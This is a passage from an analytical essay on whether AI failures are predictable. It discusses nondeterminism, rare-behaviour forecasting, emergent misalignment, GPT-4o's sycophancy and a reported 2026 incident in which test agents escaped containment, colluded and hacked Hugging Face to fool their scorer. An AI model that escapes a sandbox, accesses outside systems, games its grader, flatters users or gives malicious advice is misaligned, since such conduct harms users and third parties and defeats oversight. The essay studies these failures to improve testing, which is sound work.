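*T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly differences in score affect the probabilities. In one example, four tokens have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The first token has a probability of about 87 per cent at a temperature of 0.5, 64 per cent at 1 and 45 per cent at 2.

The software then draws a number between 0 and 1, uses it to pick the token, adds the token to the text and repeats the process. The number comes from a pseudo-random generator, a fixed rule that turns a starting number, the seed, into a stream of random-looking numbers. If two copies of a model have the same weights, text and seed, and do their arithmetic identically, they produce the same first token. They then have the same text at the second step, so they produce the same second token, and so on to the end. A chatbot's answer is therefore not random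 in the way radioactive decay is.

Users can also remove the draw by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software take the most probable token every time, but the answers may still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. A computer that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so if it adds 4 to 1,000 twice, it still has 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the result.

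The order in which a chip adds numbers can depend on other people's requests, because a server handles requests in batches and the size of the batch affects how the chips divide up their sums. Thinking Machines found that repeating one large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip gave identical results, which counts against some engineers' earlier explanation that answers vary because parallel processors finish at random times. If the server receives exactly the same set of requests again, it gives the same answers. The customer cannot predict which other requests will arrive, so an answer may look random to the customer even though an operator with the full log may be able to reproduce it.

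*Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (tianpan.co, 2026) recounts a test in which 1,000 identical requests to one large model at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. Once engineers had fixed the order of the arithmetic, all 1,000 answers were identical. Batch size can change an answer, but a larger batch does not necessarily have a larger effect. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared a different model's answer to one prompt run alone with its answers to the same prompt in larger batches. A batch of 8 changed the answer from the 58th token on, but batches of 32 and 128 did not change it. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also concludes that the cause of such variation is numerical and involves no chance.

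Such tiny differences matter when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which "have" was a hundredth of a percentage point more probable than "know" in one run but less probable in another, and the two answers then diverged. The paper's tests covered four models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, always at temperature zero. For one small reasoning model, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups was about 9 percentage points on a short mathematics competition, but only 1 point on a set of 500 problems. Differences between answers partly cancel out over a longer test, as differences between ships do across a fleet. With a more precise number format, the spread on the competition disappeared.

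### Why a repeatable answer can still be a surprise

So the second commenter is right that full control would make a model's output repeatable. For an agent, a system that uses a model to take actions such as searching the web or issuing refunds, full control would also have to include its surroundings. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a web page or database can change even when the seed is fixed. Variation also matters more for an agent, because a few different tokens can make it pass a case to a human instead of looking up a purchase.

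But behaviour can be repeatable without being predictable. The usual way to find out how a fixed model will answer a new question is to run it. After that, anyone can predict its answer to the same question under the same conditions, as with the Game of Life pattern. A reworded question is a new question, though, and there are far too many to try. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of just 20 tokens.

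An AI system's behaviour can also be predictable when its exact wording varies. A customer-service agent might refuse an invalid refund in all of a hundred test runs, wording the refusal differently each time. The shop would care about the refusal, not the wording, and those runs would be a sensible way to predict how the agent will handle the same request next time.

A developer who thinks to ask a question can find the model's typical answer with a practical test. Knowing which questions to ask is harder, and complete control of the model is not enough to work that out. Similarly, owning a pendulum machine in 1941 was not enough for anyone to know that they should use it to break notched bars of ship plate in the cold.

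### Smooth averages and uneven abilities

Developers can predict some things about a model before it exists. The best example is training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token in a text. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it fitted a curve to the losses of much smaller models and extended it to predict GPT-4's final loss. The company reported in 2023 that the prediction was accurate, although the smaller models had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power.

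You cannot tell from a loss figure whether the model will be able to do long multiplication. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored about as badly as guessing, while models above a certain size did much better. They called such abilities emergent, meaning that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models' results. The following year, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of the sudden jumps came from how researchers had scored the tasks.

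Their point is easy to see with an answer that is ten tokens long and earns a mark only if every token is right. If errors are independent, steady progress on single tokens looks like this:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

In the right-hand column the ability appears from almost nothing, but someone tracking single tokens would see it coming. So a jump in a score is poor evidence that an ability was unpredictable in principle. Schaeffer's reply does not make forecasting easy, though, because the forecaster has to find the finer measure in advance and work out how it relates to the result people want. The right measure is much easier to identify after the jump. Also, a model that gets most of the digits right is no use to someone who needs the exact answer to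 a multiplication.

The dispute was about skills that already had tests. Unintended behaviours are often harder to forecast, because nobody has measured how they vary. In his 2026 essay, Amodei describes the growth in measured skill as smooth, but says that the way models generalise from training to new situations has repeatedly proved "mysterious and unpredictable".

Experts have also misjudged how fast scores would rise. On one hard coding benchmark, the median forecast that the Forecasting Research Institute collected for 2026 was 14 per cent, and systems reached 33 per cent. That is only one miss, but it is a large one, on the kind of question that smooth trends are supposed to answer. A trend gives a good forecast only if it continues, and even Amodei, whose company benefits if people believe it will, says that this is not certain. To do better by extending a trend, the forecasters would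 have had to know beforehand which trend to trust.

### Behaviour too rare to show up in tests

Sometimes developers know exactly which behaviour worries them and still do not see it in testing, because it is too rare. If a model does something once in a million uses, independently each time, the arithmetic is the same as for a rare defect in a batch of parts:

| Number of uses | Chance of seeing the behaviour at least once |
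|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 3 million | 95% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

A failure can be so rare that a developer who runs 10,000 tests will almost certainly miss it, even though ten million uses will almost certainly produce it. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the developer can be 95 per cent confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, ten million uses would produce about 3,000 failures.

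Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day. Instead of running more tests, they try to learn more from each one. They measure how likely each query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, even if the model behaves well on the first try. Similarly, an inspector who measures how far each beam bends under a load learns more than one who records only whether it broke. To estimate these probabilities, Jones and colleagues either sample many answers to each query or read the probabilities directly from the model.

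They then look only at the most dangerous queries. Let *pₙ* be the probability of bad behaviour that only one query in *n* reaches. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and the like, suggests that under fairly general conditions these probabilities may follow a simple rule:

$$-\ln p_n = C\,n^{-k}$$

The researchers estimate the constants *C* and *k* from the ten most dangerous queries in a test, then use the rule to make forecasts for larger numbers of queries. In the made-up example below, the left side of the equation halves each time *n* grows tenfold.

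| Worst query in | −ln *pₙ* | Chance that this query produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |

A developer who ran 1,000 such queries once each would probably see nothing wrong. But among 100,000 queries, one would typically produce the behaviour more than a third of the time. Fitting the rule to the first two rows is enough to forecast the last.

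Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86 per cent of cases, but the misses could be very large. Across all the numbers of queries they tried, the average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake, and the simpler method made them 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the new one.

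Forecasts of how many queries would be highly dangerous were better, though typically off by a factor of six or seven. Because sampling whole answers takes a lot of computation, most of these tests instead measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, the method was right 75 per cent of the time about when the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The researchers also forecast how often different instructions would lead a model to pick power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions. They warn that such answers may not reflect what a model would do when unconstrained.

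The method is useful because it reduces the effort needed to test for a failure, and whether a failure is foreseeable depends partly on that effort. Testing may become easier still. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to estimate rare probabilities from a model's internal activity, which could provide better inputs for the forecasts.

The method assumes that someone has already named the behaviour, because it needs a rule for recognising it, and that the queries in the test resemble those in use. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the two differ, and acknowledge that people who want dangerous information may adapt their queries to the model. Amodei adds that a problem can arise in training without appearing in tests, because models behave differently in different circumstances. If a model behaved well only under test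 conditions, the method would give misleading results however many tests its developer ran, much as the strengthened cabin section misled the engineers who tested the Comet.

### Can anyone predict a system smarter than people?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks there is also a limit on prediction that no test can remove. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system more intelligent than any person, even if they know its goals. He reasons that if a person could accurately predict the system's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as intelligent as the system. This would contradict the premise that the system is more intelligent than anyone.

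The proof shows less than it seems to, for two reasons. First, it applies only to people who predict by thinking alone. Someone with a copy of a chess program can find its next move by running the copy, without becoming a better player in any ordinary sense. This works only if the copy gets the same inputs, which would be hard to arrange for a system acting in the world. Second, the proof rules out predicting all of a system's decisions, but not some of them. A beginner can still foresee that a grandmaster will take an undefended queen.

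Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behaviour. This rules out a universal checker, but people can still prove things about particular programs, and engineers can avoid designs that nobody knows how to check.

Yampolskiy himself accepts that people can predict an AI system's behaviour better than chance. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which moves it would make, but they knew it would try to win, and it did. Contributors to Arbital, an online encyclopedia that he quotes, say that as a program becomes more intelligent, we become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the outcome. Similarly, a taxi passenger in a strange city cannot name the next street but is fairly sure of reaching the station.

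In a passage that Yampolskiy also quotes, the physicist Michael Nielsen goes further and calls it ridiculous to claim that we could make no useful predictions about a world with dominant AI. We could at least rule out whatever the laws of physics forbid. Research on cellular automata can also support this view. According to Yampolskiy, Israeli and Goldenfeld found that some processes are predictable in broad outline even though their details cannot be worked out without running them.

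However, I don't think chess is strong evidence for this reply, because a chess program's goal is known exactly and the program can only make legal moves. The taxi passenger also assumes that the driver will keep off the pavement. Yampolskiy points out that there are endless ways to reach any goal, most of them with harmful side effects, and that the goal itself may be as vague as making the world better. We can be confident that a system will succeed and still know little about what it will damage on the way. So the reply refutes the claim that we could predict nothing about a smarter system, but it leaves much of the safety problem unsolved.

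It also requires some knowledge of the system's goals, and Yampolskiy and Amodei disagree about these. Yampolskiy holds that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same intermediate goals, because certain things are useful for almost any purpose. That is itself a prediction about systems smarter than people. Amodei considers such arguments too vague to show that disaster is inevitable, or even probable. He thinks models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from, and that neat theories about what training will produce often prove wrong. He therefore treats unpredictability as a reason to doubt confident forecasts of catastrophe, though he still considers the danger real.

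Yampolskiy concludes that AI can be made safer but never perfectly safe. Few engineers would be surprised by that limit, since nobody can promise a perfectly safe ship either. Making AI safer is close to the aim of Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, whose research programme treats predictability as something developers can measure and improve.

Their programme needs a weaker kind of prediction than the kind Yampolskiy's proof rules out. In *PredictaBoard* (2025), which adapts its definitions from their work, a forecaster uses the record of past interactions to estimate whether a future output will be valid, for instance whether the model will answer a given question correctly. The forecaster does not have to know what the model will do, just as a teacher can predict whether a pupil will answer an exam question correctly without guessing what the pupil will write. But there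 is no record to learn from unless someone can tell valid outputs from invalid ones, at least afterwards. That could become the main obstacle for work that no human can check.

Predictability alone would be a poor goal, because a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposes balancing predictability against accuracy. One measure it suggests tracks how accuracy rises as the forecaster rejects questions it expects the system to fail.

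Suppose one system answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly, and nobody can tell in advance which ten it will get wrong. Another answers only 85 correctly, but a forecaster can pick out 12 of its 15 failures beforehand, while also rejecting five questions the system would have got right. Of the 83 questions that remain, the second system answers 80 correctly, or 96 per cent. A hospital that can pass the other 17 to a doctor may well be better off with the second system, even though it is less accurate overall.

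## Were the surprising failures of AI systems foreseeable?

The hospital can pass doubtful questions to a doctor only because someone has kept a record of the system's mistakes. Developers had little or no such record for three failures that surprised many experts in 2025 and 2026. A model turned malicious after researchers trained it on bad code, a chatbot flattered its users after an update, and a large group of AI agents broke into another company's servers during a test.

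### Bad code and malicious advice

In *Emergent Misalignment*, published in February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several large models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a small, specialised set of examples. Here the 6,000 examples were requests for computer code, each answered with code containing a security hole that the answer didn't mention. The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), its answers included a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion of antifreeze-laced muffins to a user who had had enough of her husband.

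After the extra training, GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers, meaning answers hostile to human interests, 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 5.9 per cent on a larger set of 48. Without that training, it almost never did. The lower figure is the better guide to the overall rate. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the researchers fixed the 48 questions in advance but chose the eight afterwards, because the answers were interesting.

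Insecure code alone was not enough to cause the effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not arise when the training examples contained secure code, or when they presented the insecure code as educational.

The team found this by accident. In an earlier project on whether models can describe their own habits, they asked the code-trained model to rate its alignment with human values, and it gave itself 40 out of 100. In *Finding emergent misalignment*, Betley recalls being "pretty surprised" by the low ratings, but the experiment stayed a low priority for some time.

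Before publishing, the team asked researchers who did not know the results to judge how surprising each finding on a long list would be. The list mixed the real findings with other plausible ones. Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, the nonprofit where Betley works, reported that the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. thezvi's *On Emergent Misalignment*, a blog post from the week of publication, reproduces his announcement alongside replies from people who said the result was obvious. One thought it straightforward that a model trained to undermine its users in one area would turn against them in others. When Evans mentioned the survey, the critic accepted that researchers had not expected the results but said he disagreed with them.

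The survey is unusually good evidence that the failure was unforeseen, because the researchers answered before hindsight could affect them. It is weaker evidence about whether anyone could have foreseen it. Evans calls it "a little survey" in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, and it measured surprise rather than probability. Someone might call a result surprising after giving it a 20 per cent chance, which would be more than enough to justify a test. Evans adds that he knows of no theory or argument that had predicted the result.

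One commenter, Colin Fraser, said he had predicted something like it, because he expected that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways. thezvi gives him little credit for such a vague forecast. I give him more, because a developer who believed him would have known to check a model's general behaviour after any fine-tuning, even without knowing that it might praise Hitler.

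That check would have taken little work. If 5.9 per cent of answers are malicious, independently of one another, 50 answers have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. A company about to release a fine-tuned model in early 2025 could therefore have discovered this kind of failure with a small test. The case that researchers without such a model could have discovered it is much weaker, since they would first have had to think of training one. Nobody could in practice have predicted a particular malicious reply to one user, because the same model might answer the same question decently a moment later.

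### Can people predict emergent misalignment now?

The leading explanation is that the model learns a character rather than just a habit of writing insecure code. Researchers at OpenAI suggested in June 2025 that a model picks up many personas from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens a bad one. An assistant that is malicious about code but kind about everything else would be a rare character in human writing. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) attributes a more technical version to Wang and colleagues, who argue that general badness is a more stable solution than narrow badness and fits the training data better.

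If this is right, other narrow kinds of bad advice should have the same effect, and they do. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice respectively. Each model gave 1,344 answers on other subjects, of which 27, 35 and 27 per cent were misaligned.

Predicting which models will show the effect is harder. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, each with two random seeds, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned on both runs, and three more did on one run. The misalignment appeared late, after the models had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned. Schreiber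 and Goldstein therefore call it an avoidable artefact of training. But a developer can stop at the right moment only by testing for misalignment during training, and few people had a reason to do that before 2025.

The character explanation may also be too flexible. *Position* (2026), which asks for stronger evidence in this field, describes models trained only on odd preferences that gave misaligned responses in 5.9 per cent of coherent answers after training on aesthetic preferences, and in 4.5 per cent after training on scatological ones. Evans, discussing a dataset of bad taste in things like films, suggests that a terrible recommendation may be the worst a malicious character can do when someone asks for a film. That could be true, but it would be more convincing if someone had said it before the experiment. The close match with the original 5.9 per cent means little, because such rates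 depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) offers a better sign of progress. It reports that a model's internal activity on the test questions, recorded before the narrow training, could predict its alignment scores afterwards. That is much closer to a forecast than an explanation of results already known.

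Routine checks can still miss the problem. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models that had received corrective training passed the standard tests but sometimes misbehaved when a prompt resembled the bad data they had originally been trained on. Evans describes a model trained on ordinary recipes and a few for poisonous fish dishes. When asked how to make money quickly, it suggested freelancing, but when asked how to do so in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships.

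So people can now predict the general danger from published work, though not how strong it will be in a given model. This raises the standard for developers. According to Evans, Anthropic internally used models trained to answer even harmful requests, and these models had some malicious tendencies that the company had neither intended nor noticed. If Anthropic trained the models after February 2025, its failure to notice these tendencies is harder to excuse than Betley's surprise.

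### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI had more warning about sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to tell people what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that five leading AI assistants were sycophantic on several tasks, and that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. OpenAI could therefore have expected that training a model on users' approval would encourage flattery.

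On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made the model do more than flatter users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

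Among other changes, the update added a training reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launch, OpenAI tested the model's mathematics, coding and general usefulness, and ran safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. All the results looked good. But no test required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while".

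Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that this one "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) considered the biggest mistake to be trusting the automated tests and the A/B test over the testers.

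I think the missing test was the bigger mistake. Testers who feel that something is off may well raise many false alarms, and OpenAI does not say how often they had done so about earlier updates that turned out fine. But the A/B test could hardly have revealed the problem, because it measured whether users liked the answers, and a flattering model should do well on that measure.

A suitable test would have been simple. Someone could have written 100 bad business plans, presented each as the user's own idea, and counted how often the old and new models praised them. If the old model praised 20 and the new one 40, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in 500 comparisons. Short conversations might have missed some of the effect, since OpenAI found that the model's memory of earlier chats sometimes made the effect worse, but the test did not need to detect all of it.

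OpenAI's staff had foreseen this kind of failure, at least as a risk, and could have discovered the flattery in this particular update with a practical test. A company can test the same model it is about to release, and every user then gets a copy, whereas no two ships' hulls have the same flaws. It was still impossible to predict which conversation would do harm.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

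In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models ran as agents, with some safeguards off to measure their full ability. OpenAI intended the test environment to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another, but some got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages without permission, about 700 of which took part in the attack.

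The technical report that OpenAI published in August lists signs going back more than two months.

| Date in 2026 | Sign | Response at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | During training, agents with tasks they cannot complete try to get around their restrictions and leave notes for other agents | None reported |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet against the rules | An internal team notices some of this, and the messages |
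| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, which staff trace to the cybersecurity test | On-call staff decide that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of a shared service | OpenAI shuts the service down, cancels the agents' credentials and blocks the known routes |
| 7 July | — | Cybersecurity tests resume |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes only that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of the signals could have led to an earlier response.

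Some of the evidence, however, emerged only after the attack, when OpenAI searched old records and found that its training had rewarded agents for probing their surroundings and that the habit had grown over time. OpenAI also says that most of the cheating it sees is mild, such as looking up answers on public websites. An employee who traced an alert to one more cheating agent might reasonably have thought it routine, much as NASA's engineers got used to damaged O-rings. The report doesn't give the number of similar alerts that led to nothing serious, so the decision of 27 June is hard to judge.

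Another failure was foreseeable by 5 July. Staff knew by then that agents under test had seized control of one of the company's own systems, and they reacted quickly, but they closed only the routes the agents had used. The agents that started work after 7 July had the same kind of training and many of the same impossible tasks, so they had the same reasons to look for another way out. Similarly, De Havilland had fixed everything it could think of before the Comets returned to service.

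The people who each knew part of the story had not put the parts together. An internal team had seen the agents' messages in May and on-call staff had seen them in June, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize that the message board existed or understand what it meant. OpenAI as a whole already had the signs, and better internal reporting would have brought them to those leaders.

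It is hard to accept OpenAI's claim that the attack resulted from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", because each part of it was already present, though the combination may have been new. The parts were impossible tasks, agents that kept trying for a long time, and messages from other agents that led them astray. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 per cent), and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. OpenAI valued persistence in its models, and the messages had been appearing since May.

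A suitable test would have given agents some tasks known to be impossible, on physically isolated machines, and recorded what they tried. OpenAI has since built an evaluation of how often models attack the systems around them. It also says its current monitoring, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company expanded the monitoring after it knew what to look for, and it gives no false alarm rate.

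In early May, a practical test could have shown OpenAI that agents under test might break into systems outside their environment. By 7 July, OpenAI could have derived this kind of failure from what it already knew. The particular failure belongs in the fourth grade at best, because nobody could have worked out in advance that hundreds of agents would attack this company on that weekend.

Even someone who knew the outcome could get the details badly wrong. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three independent investigators, lists five such mistakes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately to get the answers to their tasks. In fact, most of the attackers were looking for information about the automated scorer to help them fool it, and many agents risked failing their own tasks to help the others.

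The account of May and June relies on OpenAI's own statements. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked the independent investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

### Did the early warnings count as predictions?

Researchers had written about such behaviour long before these systems existed. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would develop certain tendencies unless their makers counteracted them, because those tendencies help with almost any goal. For example, he wrote that without special precautions, a robot built to play chess would resist being switched off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

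*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, then at Google, and colleagues, is closer to engineering. One of its five problems is reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes. As a remedy, the paper proposed planting tempting weaknesses and stopping any agent that exploited one. Ten years later, "deception-based tripwires" are among the measures that OpenAI says it is adding after the attack. OpenAI had also published its own example of reward hacking in December 2016, a program that drove a boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race.

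On one reading, developers were warned. The 2016 paper described the kind of failure behind the Hugging Face attack well enough to suggest what to test and how to contain it. That description also fits the GPT-4o update, since a model that wins approval by flattery earns its reward in an unintended way.

On the other reading, we remember these passages because they match what happened later. Omohundro gave no date and did not say how advanced a system had to be, so no year without the behavior he predicted could have counted as evidence against him. Chess programs now play far better than any human and none has tried to break into another machine, but he probably meant systems able to reason about the world beyond the board. He also reasoned about a single system pursuing its own goal, which fits poorly with agents that gave up their own chances in order to help others.

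Nobody can say what share of such warnings has failed, because most of them have no deadline. Among the more definite warnings, some clearly overstated the danger. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released the model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The warning was about what people would do with the model rather than the model's own behaviour, and the delay may have prevented some harm, so the warning was not simply wrong. But anyone who counts the 2016 paper as a success should also count cases like this one.

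The value of the warnings also differs between the three failures. They did not predict emergent misalignment, since neither work suggests that training a model to write bad code would make it praise Hitler. People who find that prediction in them are probably reading it in with hindsight. For the GPT-4o update, the general warnings hardly matter, because the research on sycophancy was recent and specific and described how to measure the problem. For the Hugging Face attack, the warnings gave OpenAI a good reason to expect cheating, but the events of May and June were much stronger evidence that its own agents would break out. When deciding whether to resume a test on 7 July 2026, a developer could fairly ignore Omohundro's chess robot, but not what its own agents had done the week before.

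### Writing the forecast down first

Evans' survey shows how researchers can settle part of such an argument in advance. The false findings on the list hid the real ones and make it possible to count wrong guesses. Someone who calls every alarming result likely will be right about the real ones but wrong about many of the others. A future survey could do better by asking researchers how probable each result is, instead of how surprising, and which tests they would run. The second question bears more directly on whether a failure was foreseeable.

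Fixing the test questions beforehand, as Betley's team did with its 48, helps in a similar way. Informal forecasts are also useful if they are dated. In the week the paper appeared, a commenter called Janus, who had not yet read it, predicted that stronger models would show a stronger effect. Schreiber and Goldstein later found a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and the severity of its misalignment. The prediction was a success, although size is only a rough measure of strength. That same week, according to thezvi, Anthropic's Claude gave an 85 per cent chance that the experiment "would work" on a base model, one that has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Two base models in the later study became misaligned on one run out of two. This forecast is harder to score because nobody had written down what would count as working.

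Companies can also decide beforehand which evidence will make them stop. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI committed to blocking launches based on testers' impressions, even when the A/B tests look good. After the Hugging Face attack, it adopted a rule that on-call teams are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Under that rule, the on-call staff of 27 June would have had to show that the test was safe to continue. The company could make later judgements even fairer by publishing how many alerts turn out to be false.

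METR, the research organisation that employs two of the three investigators, wants independent inquiries into the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, one question would be whether the behaviour emerged suddenly or unexpectedly. That would be much easier to answer if the developer had recorded what it expected.

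In late August 2026, Cotra wrote that within six months the most advanced agents would probably be capable of setting up a hidden operation of their own inside an AI company and keeping it running. The end of February 2027 is therefore a natural date to check her forecast. But agents could have this capability without using it, so the absence of any such operation by then would not prove her wrong. Someone would have to specify before February which test would show that agents have the capability.
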